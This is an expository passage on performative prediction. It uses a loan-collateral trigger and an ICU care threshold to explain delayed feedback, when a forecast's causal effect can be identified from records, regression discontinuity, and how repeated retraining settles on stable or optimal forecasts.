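Delay alone does less harm than one might expect. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) studies a forecaster who must keep predicting while earlier results are outstanding. It measures *regret*, the gap between the forecaster's total reward and that of the best single strategy applied throughout. If outcomes come from a fixed random process, delay adds an amount to the regret that depends on the largest number of results outstanding at once. If outcomes can follow any pattern, delay multiplies the regret. In that second case, ten outstanding results raise the paper's bound by a factor of about 3.3 when regret without delay grows as the square root of the number of predictions, as it commonly does.

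The loan counts as a fixed random process because borrower and lender start afresh each week. If the result of each forecast arrived after ten weeks instead of on Friday, a learner might publish 0.20 for ten extra weeks before the results showed that 0.95 scores better. That would be a one-time addition of about 1.1 to its total loss, however many years it then ran. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025) reports that when a learner sees only the result of the option it chose, the extra regret likewise depends on the number of missing observations and doesn't grow with the length of the run.

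So slowness alone doesn't make a consumer unlearnable. But the guarantees are for algorithms designed to choose among alternatives and to match each result with the prediction that preceded it. They don't show that ordinary predictor training does either. The milder bound also assumes that the random process stays the same, and a slow consumer has more time to change its rule before the results come in.

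Vernade, György and Mann (2020), in *Non-Stationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations*, point out that if the environment changes as often as feedback arrives, every result is out of date on arrival and no learning is possible. They propose using an early signal whose link to the final result stays fixed. In the loan, the early signal could be the collateral call. Even if the lender kept moving the trigger, a learner could track it through recent calls and use old payment records to estimate a call's effect on the borrower.

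This works only if the records show the calls and a call keeps having the same effect. Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues (2023) prove in *Delayed Bandits* that early signals don't help when the link between signal and loss can change arbitrarily. If the link is random but stable, these signals help when there are fewer possible signals than steps of delay. A collateral call has two possible values, so a ten-week delay would easily meet that condition.

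### A trigger the forecasts never reach

All these counts assume that the predictor publishes forecasts on both sides of the trigger, which few predictors have any reason to do. Suppose its forecasts stay between 0.18 and 0.22. The software then never acts, and the risk is 0.20 every week. The two probabilities in the formula are equal, so the denominator is zero, and no amount of data can reveal an effect that three or eight weeks per group could have revealed if the forecasts had crossed the trigger.

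When forecasts stay below 0.30, the predictor's influence is easier to detect with human readers than with the software. The human response in the loan example is a gentle slope, so forecasts of 0.18 and 0.22 lead to risks of 0.1992 and 0.2008. Telling those risks apart takes about 980,000 weeks per group, which is too many for one borrower but feasible for a large platform. The software's deterministic rule makes its effect large but limits it to forecasts above 0.30, whereas a crowd's response may have a small slope everywhere.

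More data of the same kind doesn't help a predictor that has settled below the trigger. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such a stable point to an echo chamber, because the data it produces never contradict the model. In general, one can't learn from those data how a different model would do once deployed. Gower-Winter and colleagues saw this in simulations where an ordinary classifier handled some of the cases. The classifier soon pushed the data into a steady state, and the more cases it handled, the less often their test found the effect.

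Theoretical guarantees tend to assume the problem away. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) proves bounds on how well a model fitted to a sample will do on a population that reacts to its predictions, but it assumes that the reaction is continuous. A single lender's trigger violates that assumption, although many lenders with triggers at different values would come closer to satisfying it.

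A predictor's chance of crossing the trigger by accident depends heavily on how much its forecasts scatter. If they follow a normal distribution around 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.02, about one in 3.5 million exceeds 0.30. With a standard deviation of 0.05, one in 44 does. Fitting to short records can produce even more scatter. A crude predictor that publishes the share of payments missed in the last ten weeks will reach 0.30 whenever the borrower has missed at least three, which happens 32 percent of the time if the weekly risk is 0.20. With a window of 100 weeks, the figure is about 1 percent.

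A predictor, or an engineer testing it, could also search for the trigger on purpose. Suppose the searcher knows there is one trigger between 0 and 1 and can see whether the software calls collateral. Publishing 0.50 brings a call, so the trigger is no higher than 0.50. Publishing 0.25 doesn't, so the trigger is above 0.25. Continuing with 0.375, 0.3125, 0.281, 0.297 and 0.305 narrows the range to between 0.297 and 0.305. Each forecast halves the range, so seven leave a width of 1/128, or less than 0.01. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) describes this as learning one binary digit of the threshold per query.

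The search is slower if the searcher sees only whether the borrower paid, since a missed payment can happen without a call. Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, quantify the slowdown by treating each outcome as a message sent over a noisy channel. If the risk of a missed payment is 0.20 without a call and 0.95 with one, each outcome carries at most 0.48 bits about the trigger's position, so learning the seven bits takes about 15 weeks. If a call raised the risk only to 0.23, each outcome would carry at most about 0.001 bits, and the search would take about 7,300 weeks.

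Those figures are benchmarks, and a real search procedure may need more. Gretta and Price also prove a minimum for the average number of queries. For a search among 128 positions that succeeds 95 percent of the time, the minimum is about 12 weeks with the large jump and 5,900 weeks with the small one.

The search adds little loss compared with what it can save later. The seven forecasts in the example have a total expected loss of 2.04, against 1.12 for seven weeks of publishing 0.20. Publishing 0.95 from then on recovers the difference in a little over eight weeks. A predictor can reach this lower loss without locating the trigger, since any trial of forecasts near 0.95 would reveal the advantage. The trigger's position matters in cases like the payment holiday, where the risk falls to 0.02 and the best-scoring forecast is exactly at the trigger. Even there, overshooting by 0.01 adds only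 about 0.006 to the loss. The hard part is getting a predictor to publish a forecast far from what its records support.

Once the forecasts vary enough, training can work with weaker evidence than a significance test requires. With 300 weeks per group and human readers, the test would detect the rise from 0.20 to 0.23 only about 14 percent of the time, but the observed difference would have the right sign about 81 percent of the time. A training procedure that adjusts its parameters in the direction of each batch's difference would therefore usually adjust them the right way, even if no one had established that the effect exists. The accumulated effect grows in proportion to the number of batches, while random error grows only as the square root of that number. After ten such batches, the combined difference would have the right sign more than 99 percent of the time. For forecasts confined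 to between 0.18 and 0.22, however, the software's effect on each batch is exactly zero, so adding batches doesn't help.

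## When can the effect of a forecast be recovered from data?

In the coin-toss example, chance alone decided which forecast the borrower got. Without the coin toss, borrowers with high forecasts already differ from those with low ones, so comparing their outcomes mixes these differences with the effect of the forecast and will often suggest an effect where there is none. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) explains that this problem is worst for good predictors, because training a classifier means making the two groups as different as possible.

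*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, by Celestine Mendler-Dünner, Frances Ding and Yixin Wang, gives conditions under which records of inputs, forecasts and outcomes are enough to isolate the forecast's effect. An effect is *identifiable* if unlimited data of the kind collected, together with the stated assumptions, would determine it uniquely. A small sample can leave an identifiable effect uncertain, but collecting more of the same data can't reveal an effect that isn't identifiable.

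### The effect and its causal graph

The quantity to recover is

E[Y | X = x, do(forecast = p)],

where Y is the outcome and X stands for the inputs. The "do" marks an intervention. The expression is the average outcome for cases with inputs x if someone set their forecast to p, whatever the predictor would have published. For a yes-or-no outcome it is a probability, so it is the response function R(p) with a separate curve for each kind of borrower. Without the "do", it would be the average outcome among cases with inputs x that happened to receive the forecast p, and there may be no such cases.

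In the paper's causal graph, arrows run from the inputs to both the forecast and the outcome. A third arrow, from the forecast to the outcome, represents the performative effect.

The arrows left out of the graph reflect three assumptions. The first is that forecasts don't change the inputs, which is false for a borrower who learns about the trigger and moves money between accounts to get a lower forecast. The second is that one person's forecast doesn't affect another person's outcome, which excludes the concert traffic jam. The third is that nothing unrecorded influences both the forecast and the outcome. An operator who keeps all the predictor's inputs can be fairly sure that the third assumption holds, but an outsider who sees only some of them can't.

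### Why a deterministic predictor leaves the effect unidentified

A *deterministic predictor* always gives the same forecast for the same inputs. Suppose the lender in the loan example has thousands of borrowers, and the predictor uses one input x, the share of last year's payments that a borrower missed, which ranges from 0.05 to 0.60. Without a collateral call, the borrower's risk of missing a payment equals x. Engineers trained the predictor before the lender installed its software, so the predictor's forecast is exactly x. The software calls collateral when the forecast is 0.30 or above, and the call raises any borrower's risk to 0.95.

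The records then show a risk of x for borrowers with x below 0.30 and 0.95 for everyone else. Two explanations fit every borrower in the records. In the first, collateral calls raise the risk from x to 0.95. In the second, the calls do nothing, and people who missed at least 30 percent of last year's payments have a 95 percent risk of missing the next one anyway. The explanations differ only for forecasts the predictor never made. If a new predictor published 0.20 for a borrower with x = 0.50, the risk would be 0.50 under the first explanation and 0.95 under the second.

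The paper's Proposition 3 generalises this. Write M(x, p) for the true response and f(x) for the forecast that a deterministic predictor gives. Now define a rival model,

h(x, p) = M(x, f(x)),

which ignores the forecast p and uses only the inputs. In the records, p always equals f(x), so h and M agree on every case. They come apart as soon as someone deploys a predictor whose forecasts differ. The effect is therefore not identifiable, however many records there are. The same thing happens in a regression with two perfectly correlated variables, where no amount of data shows how much each one contributes.

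The records lack *overlap*, the condition that cases with the same inputs sometimes receive different forecasts. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) likewise points out that most risk scores are fixed functions of a person's recorded characteristics, so studying the score as a cause violates the overlap assumption.

Choosing the wrong account leads to a larger error when the effect is large. The paper considers an effect that is linear in the forecast, with strength α, and an analyst who models outcomes from inputs alone. When a new predictor replaces the old one, the analyst's expected squared error rises by α² times the average squared difference between the two predictors' forecasts. With human readers in the original loan example, α is 0.04, so a switch from publishing 0.20 to 0.95 adds (0.04 × 0.75)² = 0.0009. The software's response isn't linear,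 but the corresponding error is 0.75², or about 0.56.

The rival explanation in the loan example looks contrived, since it needs the borrowers' own risk to jump at exactly the forecast where the software acts. It is still possible under Proposition 3, which doesn't restrict how inputs affect outcomes. The paper describes three situations in which the effect can be identified. One adds the missing variation, and the other two rely on assumptions that exclude such explanations.

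### Randomised forecasts

If the predictor adds random noise to its forecasts, borrowers with the same inputs receive different forecasts, and any systematic difference in their outcomes must come from the forecasts. The paper says a new predictor has *output overlap* with an old one if, for every set of inputs, the old one had some chance of publishing any forecast the new one might publish. We can then recover the effect of each of those forecasts from the old predictor's records.

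In the loan example, noise is useful only if it moves forecasts across the trigger at 0.30. Suppose the predictor adds a random amount between −0.05 and 0.05. A borrower with x = 0.20 then gets forecasts between 0.15 and 0.25, and the records show that the response is flat over that range. Borrowers with x between 0.25 and 0.35 can get forecasts on both sides of the trigger, so their records do show the effect of a call. Normally distributed noise formally identifies the effect for everyone because it has no outer limit. But if the noise is small, it will almost never move a forecast from 0.20 past the trigger, so formal identifiability may not help in practice.

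Some predictors already add noise for other reasons, such as differential privacy, which protects individuals by making published results less precise. In lending, deliberate randomisation would mean giving applicants random interest rates to see who repays, which regulation prevents, according to the paper.

Noise in a predictor's inputs can stand in for randomisation. A student's performance at college depends on ability, but a predictor may see only a test score, which also reflects luck. Two equally able students can therefore receive different forecasts. If the analyst knows how noisy the test is, they can use these chance differences to estimate the forecast's effect.

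Before anyone trains a predictor, Gower-Winter and Krempl propose giving each case a prediction of 0 or 1 by a fair coin toss, waiting for the outcomes, and comparing the two groups with a standard significance test. They found no dataset designed for this, so they tried the method on records from the Japanese fashion site ZOZOTOWN, which had placed some recommended items at random on the left, in the centre or on the right of the page. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome, and found a significant effect in the men's section (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87). The men's effect was so small that the test detected it in only 52 percent of random samples of 100,000 recommendations. A position on a page isn't really a forecast, so this example illustrates the method better than it illustrates performative prediction.

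The test compares overall averages, so it can miss effects that cancel. If high forecasts led to collateral calls for half the borrowers and payment holidays for the other half, the average might not change. The analyst could still recover both effects from the randomised records, but only by examining the two kinds of borrower separately.

Choosing a good predictor does not always require full knowledge of the response. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a result by Kim and Perdomo, who also assume data from a randomised predictor. If the candidate predictors and loss functions are simple enough, a simple model of the response is sufficient to pick the best candidate, even when the true response is complicated.

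### A predictor more complicated than the direct link

A deterministic predictor can also reveal its effect if its forecasts depend on the inputs in a more complicated way than the outcome does directly. In the paper's example, the outcome is

y = αx + βp,

where α is the direct effect of the input and β is the effect of the forecast. The predictor publishes

p = γx² + ξx.

An analyst who knows that both effects are linear fits y = α′x + β′p. Substituting the predictor's formula into both expressions and matching the terms in x and in x² gives two equations:

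α′ + β′ξ = α + βξ

β′γ = βγ.

If γ is not zero, the second equation gives β′ = β, and the first then gives α′ = α, so the data identify both effects. If γ is zero, the second equation becomes 0 = 0, and the first alone can't determine two unknowns.

Suppose the direct effect α is 0.3, the forecast effect β is 0.5, and ξ = 0.4. With γ = 0, the records follow y = 0.5x. A direct effect of 0.5 with no forecast effect and a forecast effect of 1.25 with no direct effect both fit them perfectly. With γ = 0.2, the records follow y = 0.5x + 0.1x². Because the direct effect is linear, the x² term must come through the forecast, and dividing its coefficient, 0.1, by γ gives the correct β of 0.5.

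The analysis is vulnerable because it assumes that the direct link is linear. If forecasts had no effect and the outcome followed 0.5x + 0.1x², the records would be identical, so the analyst would still conclude that β was 0.5 and could not detect the mistake from these records.

Proposition 5 extends the result to nonlinear functions, though the forecast's own effect must still be linear. The predictor's function must also not be a multiple of any function that could describe the direct link. The paper argues that this second condition is plausible because modern models are often *overparameterised*, meaning they can represent much more complicated patterns than the one they are fitting. But a very accurate predictor closely reproduces the link from inputs to outcomes, so most of its extra complexity consists of errors. Better training may therefore make the forecast's effect harder to estimate.

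### Forecasts that come in steps

Many predictors publish a category, such as "low risk" or "high risk", instead of a continuous score. Suppose the label changes from low to high at x = 0.30. Borrowers labelled low all receive the same forecast, so any change in their outcomes as x rises must come from the direct link between x and outcomes. Borrowers just below and just above 0.30 have nearly the same x but different labels, so a jump in outcomes there measures the effect of the label.

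Economists call this a regression discontinuity design and use it, for example, to compare students who just reached the cutoff score for a scholarship with students who just missed it. The comparison works only if everything else that affects the outcome varies smoothly across the cutoff. In the loan example, that assumption rules out the other explanation, that the borrowers' own risk jumps at 0.30.

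Proposition 6 identifies the effect for everyone, not just people near the boundary, if the outcome is *separable*. This means that the outcome is the sum of a smooth function of the inputs alone and a function of the forecast alone, so a high-risk label must add the same amount to every borrower's risk. If it adds more for some than for others, the jump measures the effect only for people close to the boundary.

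### The Census experiments

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang tested these results on real inputs with simulated effects. They took characteristics such as age, occupation and education from U.S. Census Bureau records of 195,665 people in California and fitted a predictor of income. They then generated new outcomes as the sum of a linear function of the inputs, the forecast multiplied by a strength α between 0 and 1, and random noise. A second model, the *meta-model*, learned to predict these outcomes with or without the forecast as an extra input. They tested the meta-model on outcomes generated under a very different predictor, fitted to shuffled incomes, and repeated each experiment ten times.

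With a deterministic linear predictor, including the forecast as an input increased the meta-model's error under the new predictor. The fitted meta-model gave the forecast a coefficient of 1 + α and the other inputs no weight. It therefore estimated an effect of 1.5 at α = 0.5, three times the true effect, and an effect of 1 at α = 0, where the true effect was 0. Its error was high at every value of α. The meta-model without the forecast had a smaller error, which grew with α.

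The researchers then changed the original predictor in three separate ways, by adding normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, giving it squares and products of the inputs, and rounding its forecasts to four values. After each change, the meta-model with the forecast did about as well as a model trained directly on the new predictor's data.

The forecast's effect could often be recovered with only a small departure from the unidentified case. Even a little noise made the forecast useful as an input, and a moderate number of records was enough. In a version with neural networks, a network with three internal units produced the direct link, and including the forecast began to help once the predictor's network had more than three.

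The researchers also tested a meta-model built on wrong assumptions about how outcomes arose. It remained fairly accurate until the new predictor's forecasts were unrelated to the old one's. But when the true effect was very weak, including the forecast slightly reduced accuracy. A forecast correlates with the outcome even if it has no influence, and in a badly specified model that correlation can appear as an effect.

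These simulations are good tests of whether ordinary supervised learning finds an effect when the identifying conditions hold. They are not evidence that the conditions hold for real forecasts, because the researchers generated the effects themselves. None of the simulated readers acted at a trigger.

### What a fixed trigger adds

The paper's results don't cover the loan software directly, because the forecasts are continuous and their effect isn't linear. But the software turns each forecast into one of two actions, and the action can replace the discrete forecast in Proposition 6. This extension requires that the forecast affect the borrower only through the collateral call. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) proves for causal graphs that if a forecast influences the outcome only through an action, the outcome no longer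 depends on the forecast once the action is fixed.

An analyst can then compare borrowers with forecasts just under 0.30 and just over it. The two groups missed nearly the same share of payments last year, but the risk is 0.30 in the first and 0.95 in the second. If nothing else changes abruptly at the threshold, the call caused the difference of 0.65. The effect is identifiable there even though the predictor is deterministic.

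A trigger also leaves less to learn. For any one borrower, every forecast from 0.30 up leads to the same call, so an analyst who knows the effect of publishing 0.31 also knows the effect of publishing 0.95. The analyst could infer little about how a loan officer would react to 0.95 from her reaction to 0.31.

The smooth human response in the loan example would leave no such evidence. It moves the risk 4 percent of the way from its undisturbed value, x, toward the forecast. Publishing x therefore changes nothing, and publishing 1.2x raises the risk to 1.008x. Because the response has no jump, that result looks the same as a population of very slightly riskier borrowers.

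But the jump comes from the fixed rule, and people can follow fixed rules too. Kentucky's bail law set a cutoff for human judges. Their overrides would shrink the jump but not necessarily remove it.

Several things could spoil the comparison at the trigger. Borrowers who know about it might arrange to fall just below it, and then borrowers on the two sides would differ in more than luck. If a predictor publishes only a few values, say 0.24 and 0.37, no borrowers would be close enough to 0.30 to compare. If another lender uses the same trigger, the jump would include both lenders' reactions. That would mislead someone studying collateral calls, but a predictor's score depends on the combined effect.

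With several inputs, the boundary where the action changes may be a complicated surface. Narita and Yata's *Algorithm as Experiment* (2021) handles this by calculating, for each person, how often the algorithm would choose the action if the inputs were slightly altered. People with a result of 0 or 1 are well away from any boundary, so their data can't be used to estimate the effect. The estimate uses people with values in between, because small differences in their inputs would have changed the action.

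### Away from the trigger

The jump at 0.30 measures the effect of a call on borrowers who were already near 0.30. Steering outcomes would also require knowing the effect on a borrower with a risk of 0.20, whose forecast the predictor would have to raise a long way. In this example, the effect varies from borrower to borrower because a call raises everyone's risk to 0.95, whatever it was before.

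| Forecast in the records | Call made? | Risk in the records | True effect of a call | Effect implied by the jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | No | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 0.20 | No | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Just under 0.30 | No | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 0.30 | Yes | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 0.50 | Yes | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.65 |

The error can reverse the conclusion about whether steering lowers the expected loss. For the borrower with a risk of 0.10, a call raises the risk to 0.95, and publishing 0.95 gives an expected Brier loss of 0.0475, against 0.09 for leaving the borrower alone. An analyst who applied the jump of 0.65 would expect the call to raise the risk only to 0.75. Publishing 0.75 would then give an expected loss of 0.19, so the analyst would conclude that steering increases the loss.

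An analyst could tell from these records not to extend the jump to everyone. Below the trigger, the risk rises with last year's missed payments, and above it the risk is flat. If the outcome were separable with a smooth direct link, the slope would be the same immediately on either side. Matching slopes would be reassuring, but they wouldn't prove that the effect is the same further from the trigger.

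A weaker assumption gives a range instead of a single figure. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) studies how to judge a new decision rule from records made under an old one when the new rule sometimes makes choices that the old one never made in the same situation. They assume only that the average outcome can't change faster than some limit as the inputs change, and derive the tightest bounds on the new rule's overall value that this assumption allows.

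The same idea works for a single borrower. Suppose that, among borrowers who face a call, the risk is 0.95 at x = 0.30 and changes by at most 0.01 for each 0.01 change in x. A borrower at x = 0.20 would then have a risk between 0.85 and 1 after a call. Publishing 0.95 would give an expected loss of at most 0.14, compared with 0.16 from leaving the borrower alone, so steering is better for any risk in that range. At x = 0.10, the range widens to between 0.75 and 1, and the expected loss from publishing 0.95 could be as high as 0.23 or close to zero, so the bounds don't show whether steering is better for that borrower.

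The limit on the rate of change is an assumption, and it can't be checked from the records where no calls took place. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang recommend using such estimates for small changes to a predictor, then collecting new data before going further. This works better for a smooth response than for a trigger. Raising the 0.20 borrower's forecast by 0.01 at a time would show no effect for nine steps, then the full effect at the tenth.

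### Nudging the predictor itself

Engineers can also create variation by deploying slightly altered versions of a predictor. In *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026) use this variation to work out how much confidence to place in a model that engineers keep refitting to data its earlier versions influenced. Their work extends a paper of the same title by Li, Li and colleagues (2025), which produced the first confidence intervals for such models.

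The difficulty is that errors carry over. A chance error in this month's model changes the data that next month's model learns from. With a single parameter, the variance of the estimate follows

V(next) = s² V(now) + W,

where W is the variance from the current round's sampling and s is how far the next fitted value moves when the current one moves by one unit. If s stays constant and lies between 0 and 1, V settles at W/(1 − s²). For s = 0.5, an analyst who ignored the inherited part and reported 95 percent confidence intervals would be right about 91 percent of the time. For s = 0.9, the figure would be only 61 percent.

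The value of s depends on how the data respond to the model. When Gao and colleagues don't know this response, they estimate it by shifting each parameter slightly, deploying the changed model and comparing the data. One extra deployment per parameter is manageable for a policy with a few adjustable numbers, such as a tax rate or a credit-score cutoff, but infeasible for a neural network with millions of parameters.

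Their theory also assumes that the distribution of outcomes changes smoothly with the parameters, which a hard trigger violates. Raising a borrower's forecast by 0.01 has no effect on the risk if the forecast is 0.20, but increases it by about 0.65 if the forecast is 0.295, because the forecast then crosses the trigger. The apparent slope is 65, and it would be steeper for a forecast closer to the trigger, which a smaller shift could push across. The average risk over many borrowers can change gradually. If their forecasts are spread evenly between 0.05 and 0.60, raising all of them by 0.01 pushes just under 2 percent across the trigger and increases the average risk by about 0.012. However, the theory's smoothness conditions apply to individual records as well as to averages.

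### Deterministic predictors and deterministic consumers

A deterministic consumer produces the clean jump at the trigger, but it also removes a possible way to identify the forecast's effect, which is randomness in the consumer's decisions. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang consider a version of their graph in which the forecast affects the outcome only through a decision. They note that if the decision is partly random, the effect can be identifiable even though the forecasts aren't random.

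Suppose a loan officer approves half the collateral calls, and her choices are unrelated to who is likely to pay. Among borrowers with a forecast of 0.50, those who face a call have a risk of 0.95 and the others have a risk of 0.50. The difference is the correct effect, 0.45, even though this forecast is far from the trigger, and calculating it requires no assumption about separability. The software calls collateral from all of these borrowers, so its records never show what would have happened without a call.

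The officer's inconsistency weakens the average effect of a high forecast, so the coin-toss comparison needs more weeks to detect that effect. But when the predictor is deterministic, the inconsistency also provides comparisons that software that always follows the forecast could not.

Comparing a loan officer's approvals with her refusals can reveal a forecast's effect if her choices are random, but human discretion usually isn't. The judges in Virginia who were lenient toward young defendants had reasons, and a loan officer may make exceptions for borrowers she expects to repay. If those reasons are missing from the records, the comparison gives a biased estimate. An automated consumer built on a language model may do better. If it chooses its words at random and acts on nine in ten high forecasts, the tenth case can be close to a random exception, because the draw is unrelated to the borrower.

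The table shows which borrowers' records identify the effect of a call, assuming unlimited data and records of every call.

| | Software makes every call | Officer approves calls at random |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor is deterministic | Borrowers close to the trigger | Borrowers with forecasts above the trigger |
| Predictor adds noise to its forecasts | Borrowers whose forecasts can land on either side of the trigger | Borrowers whose forecasts can land above the trigger |

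To recover the effect, some forecasts in every cell have to reach the trigger. The software's consistency makes the effect of crossing the trigger large and easy to recognise, but it doesn't affect whether a forecast crosses. With a varied set of borrowers, an ordinary deterministic predictor will publish forecasts on both sides of the trigger without any experiment.

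## What does a trigger do to retraining and to the best-scoring forecast?

Engineers who run a predictor seldom estimate the effect of its forecasts. When its accuracy drops, they usually refit it to recent outcomes and deploy the new version. *Performative Prediction*, by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, provides the standard framework for analyzing where this repeated retraining leads.

### Stable predictors and optimal ones

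The framework starts from a *distribution map* D(θ), which gives the distribution of inputs and outcomes that results from deploying the predictor with parameters θ. The map stays fixed, so deploying the same predictor in March and in June produces the same distribution. The loan example has such a map because borrower and lender start afresh each week. If the predictor publishes one number p for one borrower, p is its only parameter, and D(p) is the distribution in which the outcome is "missed" with probability R(p).

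A predictor is *performatively stable* if no other predictor has lower loss on the data that its deployment produces. It is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest loss when each predictor is scored on the data that its own deployment would produce. In the loan example, the best-fitting forecast for a borrower who misses 20 percent of payments is 0.20, so the stable forecasts are the self-consistent ones, 0.20 and 0.95. Only 0.95 is optimal. Oesterheld and colleagues note that stable and self-consistent forecasts coincide under any strictly proper scoring rule.

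Even without a trigger, the stable predictor, which retraining leaves unchanged, can differ from the optimal one, which has the lowest loss. In an example from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, an input x is either +1 or −1, the predictor publishes ½ + θx, and the outcome has probability ½ + μx + εθx, where ε is the strength of the forecast's influence. The stable value of θ is μ/(1 − ε), and the optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, the stable predictor publishes 0.722 when x = +1, which is the outcome's true probability. The optimal predictor publishes 0.75, although the probability is then only 0.725. Exaggerating makes the outcome slightly more predictable, which lowers the loss, but only from 0.2006 to 0.2000.

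Retraining doesn't aim for this gain. If φ is the old predictor and θ the new one, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write their split between learning and steering as

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))],

where PR(θ) is the new predictor's loss once deployed and Risk(θ, D(φ)) is its loss on the data that the old one produced. Retraining minimises the first term. The term in brackets is steering, and retraining ignores it.

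### When retraining settles

The main theorem of Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues concerns *repeated risk minimisation*, in which engineers deploy a predictor, collect unlimited data, fit the best predictor to those data, and repeat. It uses three quantities:

- The map has *sensitivity* ε if the distance between two distributions is never more than ε times the distance between the parameters that produced them. For two weighted coins, the distance is the difference between their probabilities.
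- The loss is *γ-strongly convex* if it curves upward everywhere at least as sharply as a parabola with second derivative γ.
- The loss is *β-smooth* if its gradient changes by at most β for each unit of change in the parameters or the data.

Suppose two predictors are a distance d apart. Their data differ by at most εd, so the gradients calculated from those data differ by at most βεd. Strong convexity then limits the difference between the refitted predictors to βεd/γ. If ε is less than γ/β, each refit shrinks the gap, and retraining converges to a single stable predictor from any starting point.

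For a single forecast with the Brier loss, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is that the response function's slope stays below 1 in absolute value. Each refit replaces p with R(p). The human readers in the loan example produce a slope of 0.04, and successive refits move a forecast of 0.95 to 0.23, then to 0.2012, then to within 0.0001 of 0.20.

A second theorem limits how far a stable predictor can be from an optimal one. With the Brier loss and a single yes-or-no forecast, the limit is ε, which is 0.04 for the human readers. The actual distance is 0.013, since their best-scoring forecast is about 0.187.

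The software's trigger makes the risk jump by 0.75 when the forecast reaches 0.30, so the risk's sensitivity to the forecast has no finite bound and neither theorem applies. The slope is 75 between forecasts of 0.29 and 0.30, and 7,500 between 0.2999 and 0.30. Retraining still settles, but the result depends on the first forecast. A first forecast below 0.30 leads to 0.20 after one refit, and one of 0.30 or more leads to 0.95. Both 0.20 and 0.95 are stable, and a predictor fitted before the lender installed its software stays at 0.20, which scores worse.

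This changes when data are limited, for example if engineers refit the forecast to the last ten weeks, then wait for ten new weeks before refitting. At a risk of 0.20, a ten-week record reaches the trigger 32 percent of the time, as calculated earlier, so the typical predictor crosses it within about three refits. Once the risk is 0.95, the chance that a ten-week record brings the forecast back below 0.30 is about one in 600 million.

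Retraining on short records favours whichever state is harder to leave. In the original loan example, that state, with its forecast of 0.95, also has the lower loss, but the lower loss is not why retraining favours it. Suppose a collateral call raised the risk only to 0.50, where even the best possible forecast has a loss of 0.25, compared with 0.16 for leaving the borrower alone. The same retraining would still spend about 85 percent of its time above the trigger, because it would return below it in only 5 percent of refits.

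An individual borrower's risk jumps at the trigger, but the average risk of a large population can change smoothly. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, consider a bank that lends to everyone above a credit-score cutoff. If a loan changes each applicant's repayment probability by λ, and the density of applicants at any score is at most B, the sensitivity to the cutoff is at most λB. The same reasoning applies to the varied borrowers in the identifiability example, whose average risk rose by about 0.012 when every forecast rose by 0.01. If engineers retrain only a constant added to every forecast, the sensitivity is about 1.2, slightly above the limit of 1. If a call added 0.50 to the risk of a borrower at the trigger, instead of 0.65, the sensitivity would be about 0.9, and the theorem would apply near that setting despite the trigger.

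A smooth response also doesn't guarantee that retraining ends at a good forecast. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the only stable predictor can be the worst one available, even if the loss is strongly convex and retraining converges to that predictor. For example, if R(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p, the slope is below 1, so retraining converges to the self-consistent forecast, 0.50, which has an expected loss of 0.25. Publishing 0 or 1 would give an expected loss of only 0.10. The forecast of 0.50 has the highest expected loss of any forecast from 0 to 1, even though the event then occurs with exactly the forecast probability.

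### A trigger with no self-consistent forecast

Herbert Simon's 1954 argument that a public forecast can come true is easiest to see in a drawing, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner reproduce. The drawing is a square with the forecast along the bottom, the resulting probability up the side, and a diagonal where the two are equal. The response function runs from the left edge to the right edge. If it is continuous, it can be drawn without lifting the pencil, so it must touch the diagonal somewhere. Any point where it does is a self-consistent forecast.

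A jump in the probability at the trigger can rule out every self-consistent forecast, but only if the jump is downward. Suppose the probability is a when the forecast is below the trigger t, and b when it is at t or above. Then a is self-consistent if a < t, and b is self-consistent if b ≥ t. Both conditions fail only when a ≥ t and b < t. This can happen with a self-negating trigger, where the consumer's action makes the event less likely, but a self-fulfilling trigger, like the lender's, always leaves at least one self-consistent forecast.

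*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is over 70 percent. One type of patient has a 90 percent chance of dying without the extra care and a 20 percent chance with it. Publishing a forecast of 90 percent for these patients triggers the care, so their true chance of dying is 20 percent, while publishing 20 percent means they don't get it, so their true chance is 90 percent.

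| Published forecast | Extra care? | Chance of death | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | No | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| 0.50 | No | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| 0.70 | No | 0.90 | 0.13 |
| 0.701 | Yes | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| 0.90 | Yes | 0.20 | 0.65 |

The best-scoring forecast is 0.70, the highest that doesn't trigger care. It understates the patients' risk by 20 percentage points and leaves them with the highest mortality that any forecast could lead to.

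Complete refitting never reaches 0.70. Suppose the unit deploys a forecast of 0.90 and collects records in which 20 percent of patients die. On those records, 0.20 has a loss of 0.16 and 0.70 has a loss of 0.41, so the engineers choose 0.20. Once deployed, 0.20 doesn't trigger the care, so 90 percent of patients die and the loss rises to 0.58. The next refit chooses 0.90, and the forecasts keep alternating. Half the cohorts get the care, and average mortality is 55 percent.

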